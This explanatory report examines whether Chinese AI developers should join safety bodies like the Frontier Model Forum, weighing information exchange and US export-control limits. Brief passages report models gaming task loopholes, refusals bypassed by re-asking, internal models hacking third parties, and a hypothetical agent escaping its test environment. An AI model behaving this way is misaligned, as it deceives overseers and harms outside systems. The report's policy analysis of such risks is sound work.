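# Including Chinese Companies in International Industry Bodies on AI Safety: Shared Membership and Separate Dialogue Tracks

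## Industry safety bodies, Chinese developers and five ways to connect them

An industry safety body is an organisation of companies that sets shared safety practices, funds research or passes information among its members. The main one in artificial intelligence is the Frontier Model Forum (FMF), an American non-profit that focuses on frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability available at the time. All six of its members are American. Chinese companies build widely used models that are not far behind the American ones, and several publish their models' trained parameters, or weights, so that anyone can run or modify these "open-weight" models. Whether any Chinese company should join the FMF, and what else could connect the two groups if none does, is a question of institutional design that also involves a good deal of law and politics.

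### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) on 26 July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined on 20 May 2024, according to the dated list on the FMF's *Publications* page. That list runs to the end of July 2026 and has no later membership news. *Written Testimony of Chris Meserole* (Meserole, 2026), given to a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives on 4 June 2026, lists the same six firms. Meserole is the FMF's executive director, so his list is reliable for that date. In November 2026, every member on that list except Meta gave a supporting statement for a new FMF framework, but a missing press quotation is weak evidence about Meta's membership. The membership is incomplete even for the United States, since xAI, which develops the Grok models, is not a member.

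The stated mandate of the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) is not specific to the United States. Its *Our mission* page lists three tasks: identifying best practices and supporting standards, advancing the science of frontier AI safety and security, and helping government, academia, civil society and industry share information. The FMF concentrates on large-scale risks to public safety, chiefly chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and advanced cyber attacks. For membership, it defines a "frontier" model as one that outperforms all other models that have been widely deployed for at least 12 months. The FMF chose this wording to include more than the current leaders, so a developer less than a year behind the best can qualify. In practice, the FMF deals mainly with the US government. All five public comments in its publications list were addressed to that government. The FMF sometimes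 works abroad too, and held a side event on aligning companies' safety frameworks at the Paris AI summit in February 2025.

Member fees fund the Frontier Model Forum (FMF). Its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) lists operating revenue of $2 million for fiscal 2024 and $3 million for fiscal 2025, which is very little for a body whose members include four of the world's largest companies. The four founding companies and philanthropic donors finance a separate $12 million AI Safety Fund, which pays for outside research. The fund gave $4 million to 12 recipients in its first round and more than $5.2 million to 11 in its second. One grantee, SecureBio, built a 322-question test of how well a model can help someone troubleshoot laboratory work on viruses.

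Each member company has one representative on the operating board, which oversees the executive director, so a company that is admitted can expect to help run the organisation as well as receive its documents. The Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* page lists the criteria as frontier capability, a safety record and an intention to contribute. The founders also planned for some outside influence, and in the launch announcement, the Frontier Model Forum's *Our purpose*, they promised an advisory board of people from varied backgrounds. The 2024 version of the Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission* page still described a global advisory board with members from academia and civil society, but by September 2026 the page no longer mentioned it.

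The FMF's work on jailbreaks shows fairly clearly what such a body is for. A jailbreak is a reproducible technique for getting a model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. In July 2026 Anthropic published a draft scale for the severity of jailbreaks and remarked that no agreed framework existed. Competitors have little reason to adopt one company's scale, and if developers use different scales, a government cannot tell whether one developer's "severe" jailbreak is worse than another's "moderate" one. In November the FMF released a common version for cyber jailbreaks, which combines scores for the capability gained, the scope of that capability, ease of deployment and ease of discovery. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains, scope, and how easy* (Ferreira, 2026) likens it to CVSS, the scale the security industry uses to rate software flaws. The comparison is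 premature because, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats*, the organisation has yet to test whether different assessors reach similar ratings. If they do not, the scale would be of limited use.

A legislature could order developers to report severe jailbreaks, including developers that would rather not take part, which the FMF cannot do. But it would struggle to write a severity scale, because the scale depends on techniques that keep changing and that companies often see first, and its order would reach only companies within its jurisdiction. Companies will also exchange some information under their own agreement that they hesitate to give to an agency. FMF members have had an information-sharing agreement since March 2025. Meserole asked for clearer guidance on when information that companies volunteer to the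 government may become public, and on what antitrust and export control law allows them to share with one another.

It is harder to tell how much the FMF changes its members' behaviour. By February 2026 every member had published a framework that treats advanced cyber threats as a key risk, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026). These frameworks set capability thresholds and the safeguards a developer must add when a model crosses them. But companies had already promised such frameworks in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which they signed at the Seoul summit in May 2024, so the FMF is not solely responsible for them.

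Much of what the FMF produces is public, so a developer in Hangzhou can read the issue briefs and adopt the jailbreak scale without asking anyone. Membership adds access to the private information channel, a board seat and a role in drafting, and arguments about admitting Chinese companies are mostly about these three benefits.

### The Chinese developers

Eight Chinese companies matter most here. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) describes the position of several of them, based partly on unnamed sources. Graylin, Triolo and colleagues wrote it after attending the World Artificial Intelligence Conference (WAIC) in Shanghai in July 2026.

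- DeepSeek builds open-weight language models and intends to keep publishing its weights. The state now owns part of it, and its valuation rests partly on the expectation that the state will stand behind it.
- Moonshot builds the Kimi models and publishes weights. It released Kimi K3 just before the conference. Its best-known investor is Alibaba, a private company.
- Zhipu, which uses the name Z.ai abroad, builds the open-weight GLM models. It grew out of Tsinghua University, has taken money from city-government funds, and trained a version of GLM-5.2 on Huawei's chips.
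- Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud company, builds the Qwen models. It publishes many of them and keeps certain others closed, which Chinese lab leaders put down to business reasons. It is lobbying to get off American sanctions and risk lists.
- Tencent, which owns the messaging service WeChat, builds the Hunyuan models and has published the weights of some. It is a private company and is lobbying over its own American designation.
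- ByteDance, the parent of TikTok, builds the Doubao models. It has kept its strongest models closed and published some smaller ones. A state-backed fund took 1 percent of its main Chinese subsidiary in 2021.
- Baidu, the search company, builds the Ernie models, and in 2025 it published the weights of the Ernie 4.5 family. It is private, but in 2017 the science ministry chose it to lead a national platform for self-driving cars.
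- Huawei makes the Ascend chips that other Chinese developers use, and also the Pangu models, some of which it has published. It works closely with the government on chip supply, and it regards its place on the American lists as permanent.

"Ties to the state" can thus mean anything from partial state ownership to demanding regulation, and these ties are still changing. Graylin and colleagues report that central and local governments are both seeking shares in start-ups, and that firms planning to expand abroad often resist because state ownership counts against them there. The labs may also stop publishing their weights. Lab leaders said that no official had pressed them to close their models, but in the same month Reuters and the Financial Times reported that the authorities were considering export limits on the most capable ones. The labs may not have known, officials may have disagreed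 among themselves, or the limits under discussion may have been narrower than the reports suggested.

The conference visitors differ somewhat on how these companies view safety. Graylin found that the leading labs generally treat it as a compliance obligation. Their regulators care mainly about information security and politically sensitive content, and the labs give little priority to the risk that humans lose control of an AI system. Several people told him that American chip restrictions make this worse because a lab short of computing power will test less thoroughly, though they have an interest in saying so. Triolo was more hopeful. He saw a growing network of laboratories, institutes and standards bodies working on the evaluation of dangerous capabilities, and thought Chinese organisations had much more to contribute than a year earlier. The two accounts are compatible if the change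 has so far reached the institutes more than the companies, which is roughly what Graylin reports. That would be a difficulty for an industry body, since its members are companies. Graylin does think the labs could be open to proposals about criminals and terrorists misusing AI for cyber, biological or chemical attacks, which are the FMF's main subjects.

Carelessness about safety is not confined to Chinese developers or to companies outside the FMF. In December 2026 the AI safety company Gray Swan published a tracker that measures, among other things, how often models score well on a task by exploiting a loophole in it. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, open-weight models from Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst, and OpenAI and Anthropic models took the top seven places. But Nvidia's open-weight models were also among the worst,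 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, from FMF member Google, exploited the loophole 62.8 percent of the time. These results cover only one behaviour on one tracker.

A harder obstacle is that the FMF now treats some Chinese developers as part of the threat. Meserole devoted a section of his June testimony to "adversarial distillation", which means training one model on another's outputs on a large scale and against the provider's terms. He argued that this can copy the capabilities without the safeguards, and that anyone can misuse the copy if it is open-weight. He warned of foreign rivals using the method to speed up their own AI programmes, and noted that DeepSeek has been accused of it. A company facing that accusation would be joining a body that is organising a defence against it.

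### Tracks and arrangements

Diplomats sort international talks by who takes part. In Track 1, officials speak for their governments, as at the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which met in Geneva in July 2026. In Track 1.5, officials attend in a private capacity alongside outsiders such as academics or company staff. Track 2 is for non-officials only. Tracks 1.5 and 2 let people try out ideas without committing to them, but nobody can promise anything on a government's behalf. Company employees fit this scheme badly. A meeting among them counts as Track 2 because they are not officials, but unlike professors, they may be able to change what a frontier developer does the following week. Where the state owns part of the company, as with DeepSeek, it is unclear whether its staff are outsiders.

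Five arrangements could connect the American and Chinese companies:

1. Chinese companies join an existing body such as the FMF, with the rights and duties of other members.
2. Each group signs its own safety commitments, and the two texts match closely enough for others to compare them.
3. A Chinese counterpart body, for which the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA) and the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) are candidates, exchanges documents, observers or alerts with the international one through a liaison channel.
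4. A third party, the convenor, invites companies from both countries to a separate dialogue and sets its rules.
5. Governments hold talks and attach a group of companies to them.

Shared membership already works for less sensitive subjects. In October 2026 the Chinese financial technology company Ant Group joined the Agentic AI Foundation (2026), which has 305 members and develops open standards for AI agents. Helping agents from different companies work together is commercially useful to all members and does not require any of them to reveal how to break a model's safeguards.

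The other four arrangements leave the two groups in separate organisations. One argument for this came from a WAIC session that Graylin and colleagues rated highly. It drew on private international law, the rules courts use for disputes that cross between legal systems. Two systems do not need the same rules if they agree on how to connect. For AI, this could mean sharing a vocabulary for incidents, a form for reporting them and a threshold for treating one as urgent. The precedent was the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union, which both countries signed expecting to remain adversaries. I would not give this precedent too much weight, since navies, unlike most of the companies here, take orders from the governments that signed.

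The five approaches differ in who takes part, what the participants exchange, who can check it, and what ends the arrangement.

The choice of participants matters because people who can settle the wording of a pledge often cannot judge whether two laboratories' test results are comparable. The FMF's board consists largely of heads of policy and public affairs, and OpenAI's representative is its head of national security policy. The FMF's working group on biological risk brings together biosafety experts from inside and outside the companies. Participants can exchange anything from published documents to the working details of an attack, and the legal and commercial risk rises with the sensitivity of the information.

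Checks on developers are weak on both sides. The FMF answers to the companies whose conduct it would have to check. In China, the government-supported Shanghai AI Laboratory has the technical skill to evaluate frontier models, but it builds competing models itself, and Graylin and colleagues found little public evidence that it can demand access to a company's model before release.

A new sanctions listing or a change of policy in either capital could end an arrangement. Chinese participants at WAIC doubted that the United States would honour an agreement, and Graylin thinks Washington lacks both a structure for carrying out a technical arrangement and a political coalition to sustain one. An arrangement could also end because the organisation managing it closes. The Meridian Institute, which first managed the AI Safety Fund, announced in June 2025 that it was winding down, and the fund continued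 only because the FMF took over its management. If a dialogue depended on a single convenor that closed, it would need a successor acceptable in both countries.

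## What the companies would exchange, and the case for and against

Whether American and Chinese developers should share safety information depends mostly on the kind of information. Few people object to a Chinese company reading a published checklist, but sharing a working method for defeating a model's safeguards is more controversial.

### Five kinds of exchange

From least to most sensitive, the companies could exchange:

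1. Published practices: safety frameworks, security guidance and research papers that anyone can already read, together with comments on them and agreed terms.
2. Evaluation methods: the tasks, scoring rules and techniques that a developer uses to find out whether a model has a dangerous capability.
3. Incident reports: accounts of a particular failure, covering what the system did, whom it affected and what the developer has done since.
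4. Vulnerabilities and threats: jailbreaks that work, flaws in a model or the software around it, and information about attackers.
5. Model access: permission for another company's staff to query or inspect a model, perhaps before release or with its safeguards off.

The order is approximate, because a vague incident report reveals less than a good evaluation method, while a detailed report can fully describe a vulnerability.

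The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) separates three activities that people often confuse. Information sharing is continuous, runs in many directions and depends on trust. Incident reporting follows an event that meets a set definition, and it normally runs one way, from a company to an authority. Incident response means containing the damage as it happens. If a Chinese developer's system harms an American company, the developer may owe a report only to its own regulator, and the American company needs help with its response long before anyone has written a report.

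### How the FMF's members share information now

All six members of the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) have signed an agreement to share three categories of information, which *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* (28 March 2025) outlines. Vulnerabilities include jailbreaks and poisoned training data. Threats are attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or to manipulate it, and the people behind them. "Capabilities of concern" are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with biological weapons or offensive hacking. Nearly all of this information is near the sensitive end of the scale, so a Chinese company that joined on equal terms would receive much more sensitive information than it would on a standards committee.

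The agreement gives members a legal and technical route to share information voluntarily, with protection for intellectual property and safeguards against breaches of competition law. Before the agreement existed, the FMF helped notify researchers at the other firms when Anthropic published several jailbreaking vulnerabilities and OpenAI published reports on threats.

The agreement also limits how a recipient may use the information. The Frontier Model Forum lists nine permitted uses, all of which must serve safety or security. They include improving threat detection, preparing incident response plans, running red-team exercises (simulated attacks on a company's own model) and generating synthetic data to close a known safety gap. This rule is hard to enforce because a company that has studied a rival's weaknesses cannot easily show which later improvements it made without using that knowledge.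 Members have to trust one another, and the FMF acknowledges that sharing quickly loses its value if participants fear competitive harm or legal liability.

In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had shared information of the agreed kinds, including collections of jailbreaks. The FMF had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test datasets for "dual-use" prompts, which are questions about biology or hacking that either a defender or an attacker might ask. The update is decent evidence that members use the channel but much weaker evidence that the channel has made anyone safer, because it gives no count of the items shared and describes no attack that the sharing prevented.

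The FMF plans to pilot sharing with companies outside its membership, starting with other frontier developers. It has not named them, and its wording leaves open whether they include Chinese companies.

### Which exchanges suit rivals

Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, identify four risks of cooperating with a rival on AI safety research:

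- The work could advance the global frontier of AI capabilities, including harmful ones, because some safety techniques also improve performance.
- It could help the rival more than it helps the country in the lead.
- It could expose other sensitive information. A joint study of how AI might attack a power grid, for instance, may require details of the grid.
- It could give a hostile participant an opening to do harm, for example by planting a backdoor in jointly built software.

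They then test four areas of research against these risks. Two come out as comparatively suitable: verification mechanisms and protocols.

Verification here means technical methods for checking a claim about an AI system, such as how much computing power a developer used to train it. These methods mostly confirm what a party has already asserted, so they need not reveal anything new or make any model more capable. Bucknall and colleagues compare these methods to the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries let others fly over their territory, but only with certified sensors of a fixed resolution. However, an inspector in a data centre may learn about its security, and a participant could build a hidden way to fake compliance into the methods. To counter the second risk, they propose developing the methods in the open and paying outsiders to find flaws.

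Protocols are written procedures and standards, including company safety frameworks and common definitions of an AI incident. They suit exchange between rivals because they mostly record what all parties already know. The main risk is political, since governments and companies use standards bodies to favour their own products. Bucknall and colleagues think that Chinese participants have sometimes done this, but that it is the exception and the most influential bodies still work well.

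The other two areas, shared infrastructure and evaluations, are harder. A rival can use computing power or general research software for other purposes. Evaluations can involve weapons knowledge, and they often depend on "elicitation", or drawing out a model's best performance. The instruction to "think step by step" began as a simple prompt that improved models' answers, and some developers now build it into their products. A technique shared for testing can therefore also improve the recipient's model. Bucknall and colleagues do not say that rivals should avoid these areas altogether, and some work within them, such as research into whether test results are reliable, carries little risk.

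The paper's analysis rests on argument and historical example, and it deliberately leaves out the benefits of each area. It is about research, whereas companies would also exchange operational information, but the four risks apply fairly well to the five kinds of exchange. The table applies the risks to each kind. Its verdicts extend the paper's reasoning but do not come from the paper.

| Exchange | What a rival could gain | Suitable between rivals? |
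|---|---|---|
| Published practices | Little that it cannot already read, and some influence over standards | Yes |
| Evaluation methods | Elicitation techniques and details of weapons or hacking tests | Yes for scoring, reliability and multilingual testing; no for the rest |
| Incident reports | The method of attack, if the report is detailed | Yes for a common definition and form; case by case for the contents |
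| Vulnerabilities and threats | Attacks that may work on other systems, and knowledge of what defenders have noticed | Rarely, except to warn the owner of the affected system |
| Model access | Outputs to train on and an early view of new capabilities | No for closed models; mostly unnecessary for open-weight ones |

Even published practices carry some risk. The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) recommends that both countries publish their latest research on alignment and control, on the grounds that these techniques give nobody a lasting competitive advantage. It adds that American publication could be useful even if China did not reciprocate, because Chinese developers might build the results into their open-weight models. The claim about competitive advantage is plausible for methods of monitoring an agent, but less so for reinforcement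 learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of a model's answers guide its training. Bucknall and colleagues cite this as a safety technique that also improved performance.

Multilingual testing is probably the easiest evaluation topic to start with. A safeguard that works in English may fail in Chinese, and each side has language skills that the other lacks. The FMF published a brief on multilingual evaluations for weapons and cyber risks in July 2026, so its members are already interested in the subject.

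There is also some common ground on incident reports. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (Geneva Centre for Security Policy, 2026) proposes a common definition of a critical incident that would include stolen model weights, harmful autonomous cyber attacks and a significant loss of control. It suggests a reporting window of about 72 hours, which is roughly New York's rule, and notes that Chinese frameworks also require rapid reporting of serious incidents. Companies could agree on a common reporting form without deciding in advance how much detail to put in it.

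Sharing threat information carries a risk that no form can remove. Meserole told Congress in June that attackers linked to China, Iran, Russia and North Korea had used advanced AI agents at several stages of their operations. An American company that described a China-linked group to a Chinese competitor would risk letting the group learn what its investigators knew. Warning the competitor about a flaw in its own system is much less risky, because the competitor is the one that can fix it.

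American companies can already test Chinese open-weight models without permission, while the leading American models are closed. If the companies exchanged access, the American ones would therefore give up a good deal and gain little, unless Chinese developers offered unreleased models.

### The case for including Chinese developers

Open-weight models are available abroad as soon as their developers publish them. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) explains that the developer then permanently loses the ability to monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model, and that users can strip out the safeguards. When DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's hacking tasks, the testers got past the refusals simply by asking again a few times. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety,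 it didn’t* places Zhipu's GLM-5.2 a few months behind the best American models in capability and far behind in safety. If an American company wants to influence what a criminal can do with such a model, it has to reach the developer before release.

A sceptic can answer that the developers may not lack information, and that more documents will not help if, as Graylin found, they treat safety mostly as a compliance obligation. But American companies that catch criminals using an open-weight model could offer its developer evidence that is not in any public document. The developer cannot see what people do with copies running on private machines.

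The capability gap is also short, at least on cyber tasks. In July 2026 AISI put leading open-weight models 4 to 7 months behind the closed frontier on these tasks, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On multi-step simulated attacks, it got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. One long simulated attack cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with either Anthropic model.

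These figures cover only hacking, and AISI treats the longer simulations as weaker evidence because it has few of them. It also warns that the result does not predict whether open-weight models will match the large jumps that Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made in April. A later test gives some reason to doubt that they will. According to The Decoder, the British and American government institutes jointly evaluated Moonshot's Kimi K3 on 41 real vulnerabilities in the Chrome browser's V8 engine. Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin. Its safeguards did nothing to stop it from helping with attacks.

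A short gap is a stronger argument for sharing safeguards than for sharing elicitation techniques. If Chinese developers will have today's capabilities within months anyway, they should get the safeguards for those capabilities in the same period. But AISI describes the gap as time for defenders to prepare, so a company that shared elicitation techniques would leave its own customers less time to repair their systems.

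The third argument is that restraint by American companies alone is fragile. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports growing agreement in the American industry that progress may soon need to slow, but also a belief that no single lab can risk going first. On 28 July more than 1,300 employees of frontier companies published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier". Its central request, quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, is that the US government support "an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. The request does not name China, but it fairly clearly implies China's involvement. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* summarises the letter's reasoning: no single company or country can slow things down alone.

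Events in 2026 strengthened the argument somewhat. The Center for American Progress points out that US export controls took Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models off the market for weeks and that OpenAI agreed to a controlled release of GPT-5.6, while the government's unpublished framework for frontier models exempted Chinese open-weight models. Moonshot released Kimi K3 in the same summer. In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent rejected a pause because, he said, the Chinese would not pause.

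Anthropic's chief executive has the same worry, but he wants to involve China later, through governments and from a position of strength. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that companies must slow how fast they improve their models' capabilities. His plan, as described in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, begins with outside evaluators working inside each company. Companies in democratic countries would then coordinate with one another, and only after that would democratic governments seek agreement with authoritarian ones. He also wants restrictions on advanced chips for China and measures against unauthorised distillation, so that China does not overtake during a slowdown. Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*, notes that he admits the size of the American lead limits how far the democracies can slow down by themselves.

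This weakens the argument that fragile restraint is a reason to admit Chinese companies to an industry body. According to Fortune (2026), the letter describes tools that could verify a slowdown and hold every company to the same rules at the same time. Exchanging safety information does neither, but companies could use the exchange to work on verification methods, which Bucknall and colleagues consider among the best subjects for cooperation between rivals. That work would at least shorten the wait if governments later wanted an agreement.

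### The case against

The most common objection is that capabilities will leak to Chinese companies. In an essay on AI leadership in 2028, Anthropic argues that democracies must lead in AI and should not make it easier for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up. The company applies this to its own customers; Chhabra (2025) testified to the US Senate for Anthropic that since September 2025 it had barred access to its models from China and from companies anywhere that are majority-owned by Chinese entities. Meserole's warning about distillation raises the same concern, because access that appears to be for a safety test can also produce training data.

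The objection applies strongly to model access and elicitation but only weakly to a common incident form. Chhabra's own testimony calls advanced chips and the tools to make them the most significant controllable factor in whether China closes the gap. If that is right, the American lead does not depend on keeping reporting procedures from Chinese companies. The United States made a similar distinction in the early 1960s, when it shared with the Soviet Union the basic design of permissive action links, which prevent the unauthorised detonation of a nuclear weapon. Both countries gained from fewer accidents, and American experts could explain the early devices without revealing anything sensitive about the weapons. AI companies will not always be able to separate safety measures from sensitive information about their models so easily.

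A second worry is that the Chinese state could use its ties to several of these companies to obtain whatever they learn. An American company that cannot rule this out will withhold anything that could help an intelligence service.

Chinese companies can say much the same about American companies. Many American developers have voluntary channels to the US government, as Meserole told Congress, and a June 2026 executive order directed agencies to design a voluntary framework that would give the government up to 30 days' access to certain models before release. Companies on both sides should assume that the other government will see whatever they send. That rules out sharing most vulnerabilities and nearly all threat information, but companies could still share published practices, much of their evaluation work and the outline of an incident.

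Companies may also use safety talk for commercial ends. The leading American developers sell access to closed models and compete with Chinese developers that give theirs away, so they would profit if a safety body labeled open weights irresponsible. A seat beside Google and Microsoft would help Alibaba and Tencent lobby against American designations, whether or not they contributed anything. A body can't remove these interests, but it can make them less harmful by keeping prices and release dates off the agenda, limiting the use of shared information, as the FMF's agreement does, and publishing its standards so that outsiders can judge whether they address a danger or just hurt a competitor.

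### The Chinese objection

Some of the resistance to inclusion comes from China. Cai Cuihong, deputy director of the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance at Fudan University, favours cooperation with the United States but insists on reciprocity. She wrote in May 2026 that China would not accept "being folded passively into" frameworks for risk assessment, technology review or compliance that the United States defines alone. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, which translates her comments, cautions that such views help shape the domestic debate but are not official policy.

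Cai's objection applies to the FMF, whose American members chose its risk categories and permitted uses before any Chinese company could comment. She also warns against using AI security to justify treating civilian AI, open-source models and scientific exchange as security matters. Before the September talks between the two governments, China Central Television similarly called for a distinction between "a genuine security threat" and mere technological competition. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, quotes the *Global Times*, a Chinese state-run newspaper, describing Amodei's essay as an attempt to curb China's AI development. Falcucci, in *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, a reader's letter to the *Straits Times*, argues more mildly that people are unlikely to negotiate with someone who has just called them a "grave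 danger".

An American company might reply that somebody has to write the first draft, and that a severity scale for jailbreaks is not a tool of American policy just because Americans wrote it. This is a fair point, but it does not answer the demand for reciprocity. Reciprocity would require Chinese developers to share in the drafting and to supply their own incident reports and test results. Some that favor reciprocity in principle may be less willing to provide this information.

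Cai would accept exchanges on incident reporting, evaluation methods, red-teaming, deepfake detection and ways of tracing where content came from. Encouragingly, these are mostly less sensitive exchanges that an American company worried about leakage would also prefer, apart from red-teaming, which can produce working attacks. Cai also does not want AI governance to become a closed club of a few technological powers. That condition is harder for an industry body to meet, because a forum of six American and three or four Chinese companies would still be such a club.

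### A test case

In a hypothetical incident, a Chinese developer is testing an unreleased agent's ability to find software flaws. The agent escapes its test environment through a weakness in software that other developers also use, and it reaches a server belonging to an American company. The developer stops the agent a few hours later, and now has full logs of what it did and a fix for the weakness. The American company has neither, and its security staff see only an intrusion from China.

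The scenario is plausible. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that internal models had hacked third parties. The only difference here is that the hack crosses a border, which changes what the victim is likely to conclude. Since China-linked attackers have already used AI agents, a deliberate attack is a reasonable first guess. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University has warned that one country could mistake a malfunctioning AI system for an attack by the other.

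The developer could help by sending three things: a short notice that the agent was its own and has stopped, the fix, and the logs. The notice reveals almost nothing. The fix is useful to every developer that runs the same software, but it also reveals the weakness in the systems of those that have not yet installed it. The logs are the most sensitive because they show how the agent broke into the American server and how capable the unreleased model is.

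The American company also has to decide whether to believe the notice, since a real attacker would claim an accident too. The developer could send a few log entries, with times and commands, for the company to compare with its own records. A match would confirm that the developer's agent was the intruder without revealing the rest of the logs. But it would not show whether someone had sent the agent on purpose. To judge that, the company would need more of the logs or the word of someone it trusted.

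Time is also short. A report that arrives 72 hours later may satisfy a regulator, but by then the American company may have called in its government and publicly blamed China. The developer may need permission from its lawyers or from officials before it can send anything. An arrangement's performance therefore depends on how quickly the American company hears an explanation from a source it believes, and on whether the fix then reaches the other developers that need it.

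## Legal limits on cooperation between American and Chinese developers

Neither the United States nor China has a general law against AI companies discussing safety with companies in the other country. But American export controls, competition law, and Chinese rules on data, secrets and technology can limit these discussions. The restrictions depend on what the companies share and, under the export controls, on which Chinese company receives it.

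### What American export controls cover

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which govern exports of commercial and dual-use goods, software and technology. "Technology" here means information needed to develop, produce, use or repair an item. People can share it in an email or a conversation, so a technical meeting can involve an export. BIS keeps a control list of sensitive items. Items that are subject to the regulations but not on that list are classed as EAR99, and American companies can usually send them to China without a licence.

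Some of the information that safety staff share is probably not technology in this sense. In the test case, the notice that the agent belonged to the Chinese developer and had stopped would not help anyone build or operate anything. A step-by-step account of how an agent broke out of its test environment, or a technique for drawing out a model's best performance, is much more likely to count as technology.

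Unclassified technology or software is not subject to the EAR once it is published, meaning that the public can obtain it "without restrictions upon its further dissemination", according to eCFR's *Published* (text as of 13 August 2026). Posting it on an open website, making it available in a library or presenting it at a conference that anyone can attend counts as publication. So does sending a manuscript to a foreign co-author or a journal's reviewers with the intention of publishing it. The main exception relevant to AI companies is certain encryption software, which stays controlled even after publication. A Chinese company can therefore read the FMF's public issue briefs whatever its legal status in the United States.

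Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *"Technology" or "software" that arises during, or results from, fundamental research* (2023), the results of fundamental research are also outside the EAR if the researchers intend to publish them. This exclusion does not cover controlled material that a company supplies for the research. An American developer that gave a Chinese laboratory confidential details of a model for a joint paper could not rely on the paper's eventual publication to exempt those details.

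Information can count as published even if people must pay or join an organisation to get it, as long as any interested member of the public could do so. BIS stated this in a rule printed in the Federal Register (2024), in reply to a standards organisation that said it gave its documents only to members who paid dues and accepted its terms. The FMF's private channel would not meet this condition, because the FMF admits only frontier developers and the channel exists to keep the information among them.

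### What an Entity List entry changes

The Entity List names foreign organisations that the US government considers a risk to its national security or foreign policy. A committee from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, and sometimes the Treasury, decides which organisations to list. The committee can add a name by majority vote but must agree unanimously to remove one, so a single department can keep a company on the list.

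The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added Huawei to its Entity List on 16 May 2019, which meant exporters needed a licence to send Huawei or its listed affiliates anything subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). BIS added Zhipu on 16 January 2025, eight months after the company signed the Seoul Commitments. The notice in the Federal Register (2025) lists Zhipu's main company and nine related ones, on the grounds that they advance China's military modernisation through AI research. It requires a licence for all items subject to the EAR, with a presumption that BIS will refuse applications. Zhipu replied that the decision lacked a factual basis and that it already had the core technology it needed, according to Yicai's *China's Zhipu AI Says Being on US Trade Blacklist Won't Have Big Business Impact*.

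In practice, Zhipu's listing changes how a safety exchange can handle information in the residual EAR99 class. An American company can usually send such information to an unlisted Chinese developer without a licence, but it needs one to send it to Zhipu. The listing does not extend export controls to published information or forbid Americans to meet Zhipu's staff or receive information from them.

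Business with Huawei and Zhipu has continued. Global Times (2026) reports that Qualcomm and Huawei agreed on 5 October 2026 to license each other's patents in several fields, including AI. In the same month, Amazon's cloud business made Zhipu's GLM-5.3 model generally available to its customers. Huawei is also a member of the Agentic AI Foundation. These cases show that a listing does not rule out all dealings, but they are weak evidence that a confidential safety exchange would be allowed. The EAR separately excludes published patents, and by offering GLM-5.3, Amazon mostly receives technology from Zhipu rather than sending it any.

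### The exception for standards work

Huawei's listing caused an immediate problem for American companies, because Huawei took part in the committees that write telecommunications standards. If their engineers explained a proposal at a committee meeting, they might be exporting technology to Huawei. BIS took five years to reach its current position on this.

- In May 2019 it issued a temporary licence that let American companies work with Huawei on 5G standards. It later extended the licence to August 2020.
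- In June 2020 it authorised the release of certain low-level technology and software to Huawei within recognised standards organisations. The permission did not cover other companies on the Entity List, and American companies stopped sharing information in some standards bodies because those companies were present.
- In September 2022 it widened the permission to everyone listed under the main Entity List provision. By then it had listed over 400 further organisations under other provisions, and the permission did not reach them.
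- On 18 July 2024 it took qualifying standards work out of the EAR altogether, whichever restricted company is in the room.

A week later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Standards-Related Activities and the Export Administration Regulations; Corrections* (2024) corrected some Entity List wording that the July rule had changed by mistake. BIS issued the July rule as an interim rule and invited comments, so a company should check the current wording of section 734.10 before relying on it.

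The exception in the 2024 rule has two conditions. The technology or software must be EAR99, controlled only for anti-terrorism reasons, or in certain categories of encryption. The work must also concern a standard that is published or that the participants intend to publish. BIS defines a standard broadly, as a document that sets rules, guidelines or characteristics for products or related processes "for common and repeated use". The exception covers writing, revising, interpreting and applying a standard, including the procedures for checking that a product conforms.

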